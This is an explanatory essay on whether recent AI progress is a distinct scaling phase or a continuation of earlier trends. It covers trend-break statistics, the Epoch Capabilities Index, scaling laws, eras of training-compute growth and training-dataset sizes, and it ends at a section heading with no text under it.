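# Is progress in AI a distinct scaling phase or a continuation of earlier trends?

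## What would count as a new phase of AI progress

Language models are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and do other tasks. They have improved quickly since the early 2020s, while their developers have spent far more on each generation. Some analysts say that AI has left an experimental period and entered a distinct phase of large-scale growth. Others say that it is following earlier trends and that only the scale has changed.

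Much of this disagreement is about the word "phase", which can refer to three different changes. In a change of rate, some quantity starts growing at a lastingly different speed. In a change of cause, progress comes from a different source, whether or not its speed changes. In a change of use, AI moves from trials and research into large-scale production and everyday work. A person can consistently accept that any one of these has happened and deny the other two.

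The rate of AI progress can hold steady while its cause changes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight machine-learning research problems to 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and compared each model's final result with that of the best human expert. The models' results, as a fraction of the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically clear break, even though developers began to release leading models trained in a new way in September 2024. The 95% interval on the doubling time is wide (8.4 to 29.8 months), so the analysis could have missed a modest change in speed, but a reader could not infer from these results when the new method was introduced.

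Models can also improve faster without being used more. Suppose an insurer is testing models on its claims, and a better one arrives every few months. The share of claims that the models handle stays near zero while the insurer connects them to twenty-year-old software, settles who answers for a wrong decision and retrains its staff. The faster progress would be visible in test scores but not in the insurer's accounts. Use can also grow faster without better models, when an old model becomes cheap and familiar enough for everyone to use.

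### The vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running data through it and changing those numbers to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

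In the pretraining stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, it tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A reasoning model learns, largely through RL, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A frontier model performs at or near the best level available when it is released.

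Generating long intermediate steps uses more inference compute but improves a model's work. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one model, Anthropic's Opus 5.0, at three levels of reasoning effort. To reach the same result as human experts, it needed roughly 1.7 times as much computing time for its experiments as they did at the lowest level, and about a fifth less at the highest. Both estimates have wide intervals, but the difference is in the expected direction. Developers can therefore improve results without training a bigger model, which is one reason analysts debate the cause of AI progress separately from its rate.

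The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It scores 137.6. GPT-5, released that August, scores 150.0 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch labels this compute estimate "speculative". If it is roughly right, GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher with about a sixth of the training compute, so something other than total training compute must explain the gain.

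Growth rates are usually given as doubling times, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A doubling time of *m* months means growth by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*m* each year. Doubling every 12 months is therefore twofold growth a year, every seven months is about 3.3-fold, and every four months is eightfold. Doubling times can make a large change sound small. A fall from seven months to four, for example, more than doubles the yearly growth factor.

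Steady doubling also plays tricks on the eye. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After one, two, three and four years it stands at 4, 16, 64 and 256. On an ordinary axis the yearly gains are 3, 12, 48 and 192, and the curve seems to take off in the last year. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, each year adds the same distance, because each year multiplies the quantity by four. In symbols, if *D* is the doubling time, then

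N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D), and so log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/D,

which is a straight line with slope 1/*D*. Nothing about the growth changed in those four years. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, then, a steep upward curve on an ordinary axis is no evidence of a new phase. A change in rate is a bend in the logarithmic line.

### How to test for a break

Nearly every real series fluctuates, so analysts need a way to tell a change in trend from noise. They usually start by fitting one straight line to all the points, then two lines, one to the points before some date and one to the points after. Each line is chosen to minimize its squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the line and the points. S₁ is the squared error of the single line, and S₂ is the combined squared error of the pair. If S₂ is much smaller than S₁, the date is a candidate for a trend break, a date at which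 one fitted line stops describing the series and another describes it better.

"Much better" needs a definition, because two lines can never do worse than one. (The analyst could always draw the same line twice.) The Chow test, after the economist Gregory Chow, supplies one. With *n* points and two parameters per line, the statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] ÷ [S₂ / (n − 4)].

The numerator of F is the reduction in error per added parameter, and the denominator is the remaining error per degree of freedom (data points minus fitted parameters). If the extra line fit only noise, F would usually be near 1.

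The textbook threshold for F assumes that the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data, which is seldom true. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for this when they tested for a break in compute multipliers, which they measured alongside final results. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time human experts needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. They computed F at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side, and took the largest value. They then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break, by shuffling the real data's deviations from a single trend line, and ran the same search on each. The real series peaked at F = 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and fewer than one in a thousand of the artificial series reached a peak that high. The doubling time was 14.0 months before that date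 and 3.0 months after it. The date of a break is often harder to establish than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the best date fell on 11 December in only 48% of the draws.

Segmented regression is a close relative, in which a program searches for the break and decides whether to have one at all. It needs a price for complexity, and a common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

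BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n),

where *p* is the number of parameters. Lower is better. An extra line earns its place only if it cuts the error by more than its parameters cost.

Predicting later data is a harder test for a curve than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly. An analyst fits each candidate curve to the earlier points only, then measures how far it misses the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found a speed-up on three of four measures, tested eight candidate curves this way, scoring each on the following six months, then adding one more data point and repeating the test.

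All of these methods can confuse a level shift with a change of slope. A level shift is a one-off jump in a series, with or without a change of slope. If the slope stays the same, progress continues at the old speed from a higher starting point, but if it changes, the gap from the old trend keeps widening. Only a change of slope is a change in rate as defined here. A level shift might still mark a change in cause, since a new technique can produce a one-time improvement without affecting the speed of later progress.

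### A worked example

The ten models in this table each set a record on the ECI when they came out. The scores come from Epoch AI's edition that runs to June 2026. The last two columns show how far each model is above (+) or below (−) the fitted line. The first of these columns uses a single line through all ten models, and the second uses two lines with a break between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

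| Model | Released | Years after GPT-4 | ECI | Miss, one line | Miss, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0.00 | 125.8 | +7.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 0.96 | 126.9 | −4.0 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1.17 | 128.8 | −4.8 | +0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 1.27 | 130.0 | −4.9 | +0.9 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 1.76 | 142.7 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 2.09 | 147.1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
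| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 2.40 | 150.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 2.68 | 153.4 | +0.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 2.98 | 157.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 3.11 | 161.3 | +2.4 | +1.3 |

The slope of a fitted line is one sum divided by another. The first sum multiplies each model's difference from the average date by its difference from the average score, then adds up the products. The second adds up the squared date differences. The slope is 116.7 / 8.93, or 13.1 points a year, for all ten models; 2.84 / 1.01, or 2.8 points a year, for the first four; and 17.79 / 1.35, or 13.2 points a year, for the last six.

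The sum of squared misses is S₁ = 128.9 for the single line. For the two lines, it is 2.7 on the early models and 3.6 on the later ones, so S₂ = 6.3. The Chow statistic is then (122.6 / 2) ÷ (6.3 / 6), or about 58. For a date fixed in advance, any value above 5.1 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The BIC is lower for two lines (6.9) than for one (30.2), even after counting the choice of date as a fifth parameter. The prediction test also favors two lines. A single line fitted to the seven models up to GPT-5 misses the next three by 3.8 points (root mean square), while a line fitted to only o1, o3 and GPT-5 misses them by 1.8.

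That is close to decisive as a description of these ten numbers, but it is much weaker evidence of a lasting change in rate.

The early slope is based on only four models, three of which came out within four months of each other, so one end of the line depends on GPT-4 alone. Without GPT-4, the other three rise at 10 points a year, which is not very different from the later slope of 13. GPT-4's own score is also uncertain. In a later edition, Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and moving the score across that range, with everything else fixed, changes the early slope from about −1 to 7 points a year. Those values are all below 13, so the slope still increases, but "from 3 to 13" is far more exact than the data allow.

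The break date is also a problem because it was chosen by looking at the scores. Cutting the series one model earlier leaves a squared error of about 20, and cutting it one model later leaves about 78, so the table uses the date that fits best. The threshold for F should allow for that search, as Jaffe and Sherburn's does. It should also allow for the scores being records, which can never fall, so their errors are not independent as the Chow test requires. The threshold of 5.1 allows for neither, though an F of 58 would probably clear a stricter one that did.

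On the date of o1's release, the early line is at 130.4 and the later line is at 142.3. This jump of about 12 points is a third of the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. A single line through all ten models rises 13.1 points a year, almost exactly as fast as the later line, because it averages the slow early stretch with the jump. Someone who compared the recent pace with the average since GPT-4 would therefore find no acceleration.

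How much of the break is a jump and how much is a change in slope depends on which changes the analyst allows. If the two lines must be parallel, allowing only a jump, the squared error falls from 129 to 68 and the speed is 8.7 points a year throughout. If the lines must meet at the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing only a bend, the error is 33 and the speed rises from 4.4 to 16.8 points a year. Allowing both reduces the error to 6.3. The data favour allowing both, but the estimate of the recent pace changes from 8.7 to 16.8 depending on a choice that most readers of a chart would not notice.

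The choice of models also matters. Epoch AI counts 17 further record-holders after GPT-4 up to June 2026, and this table shows nine of them. One of the omitted models is o1-mini, which took the lead in September 2024 with a score of about 136.6. Including it splits the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 into two steps of six or seven points, three months apart. Epoch also refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores change. With the values in its later edition, the two slopes are 2.4 and 13.6.

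### The choice of scale

The example so far depends on a point of ECI meaning the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Unlike FLOP, dollars and megawatts, the ECI has no true zero or fixed unit. Epoch AI sets its range by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This choice alone affects neither F nor the ratio of two slopes, because both stay the same when the whole scale is shifted or stretched evenly. Epoch therefore says that relative changes in slope are meaningful but absolute slopes are not, and that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

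That claim rests on the index's assumption that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores. The assumed shape of σ determines how many units of C separate a score of 50% from one of 88%.

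Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this makes the distances between models a product of the assumption. He grants that using a different S-shaped curve would not change the broad picture. His larger objection is that the method requires every benchmark to follow a curve of the same shape, differing only by a shift and a stretch. Without that requirement, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

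If he is right about that, a bend in an index of this kind is evidence of a change in progress only if there are good reasons to prefer the index's scale to one that removes the bend. The ten scores in the table rise at every step, and any series that only rises can be put on a straight line by relabelling the vertical axis, spreading out the values where progress looked slow and squeezing them where it looked fast. This keeps the models in the same order. The case for Epoch's scale is that it reproduces scores across dozens of tests with few parameters. That is a statistical convenience, and nobody has checked the scale against a physical quantity, as one can with a thermometer.

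The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each model: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI first appeared, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 13.2 ECI points a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four and a half months, or grows about sixfold a year. Neither measure is obviously the right one to trust. Lewis points out that METR's figures for two successive Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, are 293 and 719 minutes. If every minute counted as an equal unit of capability, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

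Whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend on the measure, even within a single experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same models on the same eight problems and measured their progress in two ways. Their compute multiplier, which measures how fast the models reach an expert's score, shows a sharp acceleration in December 2025. The quality of the models' work when the budget runs out shows no clear break from the earlier trend (bootstrap p-value of 0.12).

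Agreement between measures helps only if the measures are independent, and Lewis suspects that the ECI and the time horizon are not. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and in the ECI's own fit they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's task set also combines short, simple items with longer ones. In both cases, the kind of task being measured may change at about the point where the trend bends. Lewis calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive, which seems fair. It means that the two bends in 2024 are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, though progress may still have sped up. Epoch AI accepts that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists.

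Claims about a change in rate are best supported for inputs, such as training compute and spending, and less well supported for capability. Claims about what caused a change, or about how AI is used, need different kinds of evidence.

### Signs to look for

A change in rate would show in these ways:

- A logarithmic line for a quantity with natural units, such as FLOP or dollars, turns steeper or flatter and stays that way, and the new line predicts later points better than the old one does.
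- For capability, a change of slope (and not only a jump) survives the removal of any single model, and appears on measures that have no tests in common.

A change in cause:

- Scores keep rising while the earlier source of progress stands still or shrinks, as the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggest.
- Developers move a large share of their computing from pretraining to RL, or to inference.
- Researchers remove the new ingredient, keep everything else the same, and lose the gain.

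A change in use:

- Firms go from pilots to daily production, and keep paying after the trial ends.
- The number of tasks that people hand to AI grows quickly. Inference compute is a poor substitute for this count, because a reasoning model uses more of it per answer even when nobody new is asking.

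## The record of training compute

Analysts who want to date a new phase of AI usually start with training compute, because it has the longest record. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez explained in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that new ideas and data are hard to measure, but anyone can estimate the number of operations in a training run if the paper describing it is detailed enough. One method is to count the operations for one training example and multiply by the number of examples. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of top speed they probably reached, which OpenAI usually assumed was a third.

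The two methods of estimating training compute nearly agree for AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). The chip-time method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the counting method gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The estimates are not always this close. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and only to the nearest power of ten for older ones. But the record ranges from tens of thousands of operations in the 1950s to more than 10²⁶ today, so errors of this size have little effect on the long-term trend.

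### Why compute predicts performance

Training compute matters because performance follows it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). They measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the word that comes next. When they divided the compute well between a bigger model and more data, the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, for small and large runs alike. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Fitted formulas of this kind, which predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, are called scaling laws.

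Dividing the compute well requires knowing what a run costs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find the corrections takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

With a fixed amount of training compute, a model twice as big can be trained on only half as much data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute (*C*) should go into model size, with the number of parameters (*N*) growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training data (*D*) as C^0.27.

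Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed about the split. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss gives the condition

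αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more data. Then *N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), *D* grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and the part of the loss above *E* shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for *N* in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as big and trained on about 3.2 times as much data. The earlier recipe gave factors of 5.5 and 1.8.

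Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to method. Kaplan's team had used the same number of tokens in every run, and the same schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule, so training on less data looked less useful than it was. Many of the models Kaplan's team trained were also very small. To test their own recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam across many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

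If compute grows by a fixed factor every year, the formula implies that the removable part of the loss shrinks by a fixed proportion every year. This is the purest form of the continuation view, since progress can go on without anything having to change. But Chinchilla was much better than an earlier model trained with the same compute, so a record of compute alone will miss some of the progress.

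Developers have since deliberately moved away from seeking the lowest loss per unit of training compute. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained far beyond it, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run for millions of users. The best ratio may also depend on data quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann's fit, cites a finding that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

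### Dividing the record into periods

Amodei and Hernandez plotted the best-known large training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. The compute used in these runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI added older systems and found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. That is roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

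Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems, about eight times as many as the 2018 analysis. They proposed three eras. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They argued that from late 2015 a separate group of very large systems appeared, far above the main trend, whose compute doubled about every 10 months. This table gives their more exact estimates, with 95% intervals.

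| Analysis | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× (1.3 to 1.6) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022, without the largest | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× (2.5 to 6.9) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015 to 2022, the largest only | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× (1.6 to 2.9) |

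The estimates of 11.5-fold and 4.3-fold annual growth both include the mid-2010s, but they differ mainly because they cover different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's 2018 trend line was a fair description of a short period that happened to end with systems trained on unusually large amounts of compute.

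It was a bad forecast, though. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for another 31 months, the largest system in May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 was the largest system of that year, and it used only 1.5 times as much, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite.

### The break around 2010

The first break appears in every check that Sevilla and colleagues tried. If the break is placed at 2010 and the largest systems are included, the doubling time falls from 21.3 to 5.6 months. If it is placed at 2012, the more familiar date because of AlexNet, the doubling time falls from 19.6 to 5.7 months. Counting only systems that set a compute record, it falls from 19.9 to 7.2 months, and the intervals for the two estimates do not overlap. Vision and language systems have similar doubling times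 when analyzed separately (6.0 and 4.8 months), but game-playing systems show no consistent trend.

The early period has only 19 systems in almost 60 years, but compute grew by nearly ten orders of magnitude over that time. Even a tenfold error at one end would therefore change the slope of the trend line by only about a tenth.

This is strictly a change in rate, because Sevilla and colleagues saw a steeper line after the transition but no jump. Training compute is a physical count, so the objections to capability indices do not apply. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to date the transition to 2010 rather than 2012 because, before AlexNet, researchers were already training on GPUs and deep networks were already outperforming other methods in speech recognition.

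The cause of the growth changed at about the same time. Before 2010, researchers mostly got more compute because chips improved. If chip performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so fourfold annual growth in compute requires another factor of 2.8. OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and to a lesser extent to specialised chips.

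### The disputed break of 2015–16

The case for a third era is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the selection. They counted a system as large-scale if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. The size of the jump is also unsettled, since it is given as 10 to 100 times the main trend in the paper's abstract and 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion.

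Stella Biderman, an AI researcher who posts as StellaAthena, called the distinction "rather suspicious" in the comments on the team's LessWrong post of the same title (2022). It looked to her as if the authors had put a different label on a handful of each year's most expensive models, and she asked why systems such as Turing NLG and GShard were left out. She also suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions.

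Jaime Sevilla replied that he stood by the distinction because companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship systems around 2016, but he conceded that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". He wrote that thirteen systems could reasonably go on either side. He also said that restoring systems the team had excluded did not change the conclusions much, though the dataset was certainly biased. The team later added a test of three thresholds to the paper. These put 20, 26 and 32 systems in the large-scale group, with doubling times of 10.3, 10.7 and 11.6 months respectively.

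That answers the worry that the slope depends on the threshold, but it does not show that there are two kinds of system. Drawing a line through a single cloud of points and keeping the upper part will also produce a group above the trend, and moving the line a little will not change that group's slope much.

The paper's counts allow a rough check of whether the large-scale systems form a separate group. Of its 83 systems from 2016 to 2022, 20 score above 0.76 and 12 more score between 0.54 and 0.76. If all 83 came from one bell-shaped distribution, about 19 would score above 0.76 and about 6 would fall in the band below it. The large-scale group is therefore about as big as a single distribution would produce, and the band below it holds about twice as many systems as expected, where two separate groups should leave a gap. This is not the pattern one would expect from two groups, but 83 systems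 are too few to rule out a second.

The estimated growth rate after 2016 also depends heavily on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without them, the training compute of record-setting systems doubles every 7.5 months after 2016, almost the same as the 7.2 months before 2016.

Sevilla and colleagues also argued from cost. They doubted that earlier budgets would have led anyone to expect the estimated $35 million spent on AlphaGo Zero or the about $12 million spent on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. This spending is evidence of a change in who paid and why. But they wrote that they were "not confident" in the split in compute itself, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, lists the third era among its more speculative contributions. Even if the group is real, it shows a jump in compute followed by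 slower growth rather than a lasting acceleration.

### Steady growth after 2018

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates of training compute. They showed that compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). Allowing for a change in growth rate or a sudden jump did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch could not rule out a recent acceleration, because its growth estimate for the two years after February 2022 ranged from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

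Compute growth in frontier models, which Epoch defined here as the ten largest by compute at any time, slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018, so this break does not indicate a new phase of faster growth. With the AlphaGo outliers removed, allowing a bend in the trend line lowers the BIC from 222.4 to 201.5, and the bent line outperformed the straight line in every one of Epoch's resampled datasets. The date of the bend is uncertain, with a range of October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch suggested, only as a plausible explanation, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

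Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, faster than for the field as a whole, mostly because language models were catching up. They started well below the largest systems in other fields, reached them around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and then slowed to about 5-fold a year. An analyst who plotted only language models could mistake this catch-up for a field-wide boom in the late 2010s, when the field as a whole was still growing at its earlier rate.

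The jump to GPT-4 also fits that path. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, growth of 4 to 5-fold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵. This test slightly favors a match, because those rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch found rates of 3.2 to 6.9-fold a year, depending on the group of models. Those rates give about 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is well inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible model would have been.

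Newer estimates barely differ from earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in 2026, gives a single growth rate of 5-fold a year for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. But developers of closed models rarely publish the information needed to estimate their compute. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI could list was still xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Steady 5-fold growth is therefore mostly an assumption for the leading models of 2026.

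### When the best models stopped being the largest

GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model that OpenAI trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's total training compute is about a fifteenth of that.

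Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in where OpenAI spent its compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that include RL. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

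OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

Like GPT-5, most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used by these models therefore grew at most about 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 5-fold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competitors.

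Kaplan's exponent implies that fivefold annual growth in compute would lower the loss by about 8% a year, and 1.6-fold growth by about 2%. The exponent comes from far smaller models and does not directly predict test scores. Still, pretraining at the slower pace seems unlikely to explain the ECI's 24-point rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The shift toward post-training could not continue at its initial pace. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and any large increase after that would substantially raise the total. Epoch expected the gains that required little extra compute to last not much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began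 releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a credible estimate of its training compute would be a good test of that prediction.

### Compute outside the final run

All these series count only the run that produced the finished model. That made sense when nearly everything else was small or unreported. It makes less sense now that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one. A developer or analyst must then decide whether to include the large model's compute in the total. OpenAI also used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final runs.

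Total compute at the leading developers has kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. GPT-5's smaller training run therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had less compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024.

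Inference already used a lot of compute before reasoning models, so its growth alone does not mark a new phase. Amodei and Hernandez wrote in 2018 that most neural-network compute went to running models rather than training them. With reasoning models, extra inference compute now also improves the answers.

The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than training compute. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that it grew 2.5-fold a year. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. By 2026, its successor, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of an estimated 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch. Together, these two trends would increase training compute 3.5-fold a year, less than its 5-fold growth. The rest may come from developers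 using a larger share of their best cluster or joining several clusters, though the data series also cover different periods and systems.

None of those sources can grow without limit. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch points out that the leading developers have grown faster than that supply by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do forever. The next change in rate could easily be a slowdown, even without limits on data, money or electricity.

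The compute record supports a new phase, in the sense of a change in growth rate, only around 2010. It shows no lasting acceleration after ChatGPT or the first reasoning models. From September 2024, it supports a change in the cause of progress, as developers found more to gain from RL and inference than from a larger pretraining run. But the record counts only final training runs, so it cannot measure how much of the later progress came from that change.

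## Training data and algorithmic efficiency

Besides compute, a training run needs data and methods for turning data and compute into performance. A lasting change in how fast data grows or methods improve could mark a new phase. A shortage of data could also end a phase, because larger training runs need more text and the supply of human-written text is limited.

### How fast training sets have grown

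*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that language models' training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0), based on a logarithmic line fitted to data from about 80 models. *Trends in training dataset sizes* estimates 1.6-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates 3.7-fold. These estimates come from different collections of models, so the differences between them are not evidence of a speed-up. *Trends in training dataset sizes* also reports a possible jump in dataset sizes around 2014–15, but the analysts thought their small sample might have produced it.

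Most of the growth follows from compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of parameters is *D*/20. Putting that into the formula for training compute gives

C = 6ND = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D², and so D = √(C/0.3).

For a training run the size of GPT-4's, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule gives 8.4 trillion tokens and about 420 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the real figures. For a run with a hundred times the compute, the rule gives 84 trillion tokens and 4.2 trillion parameters. The data grows only tenfold because the model also grows tenfold, and compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

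By the same rule, if compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This is close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues measured, so dataset sizes add little independent evidence for or against a new phase.

### The stock of human text

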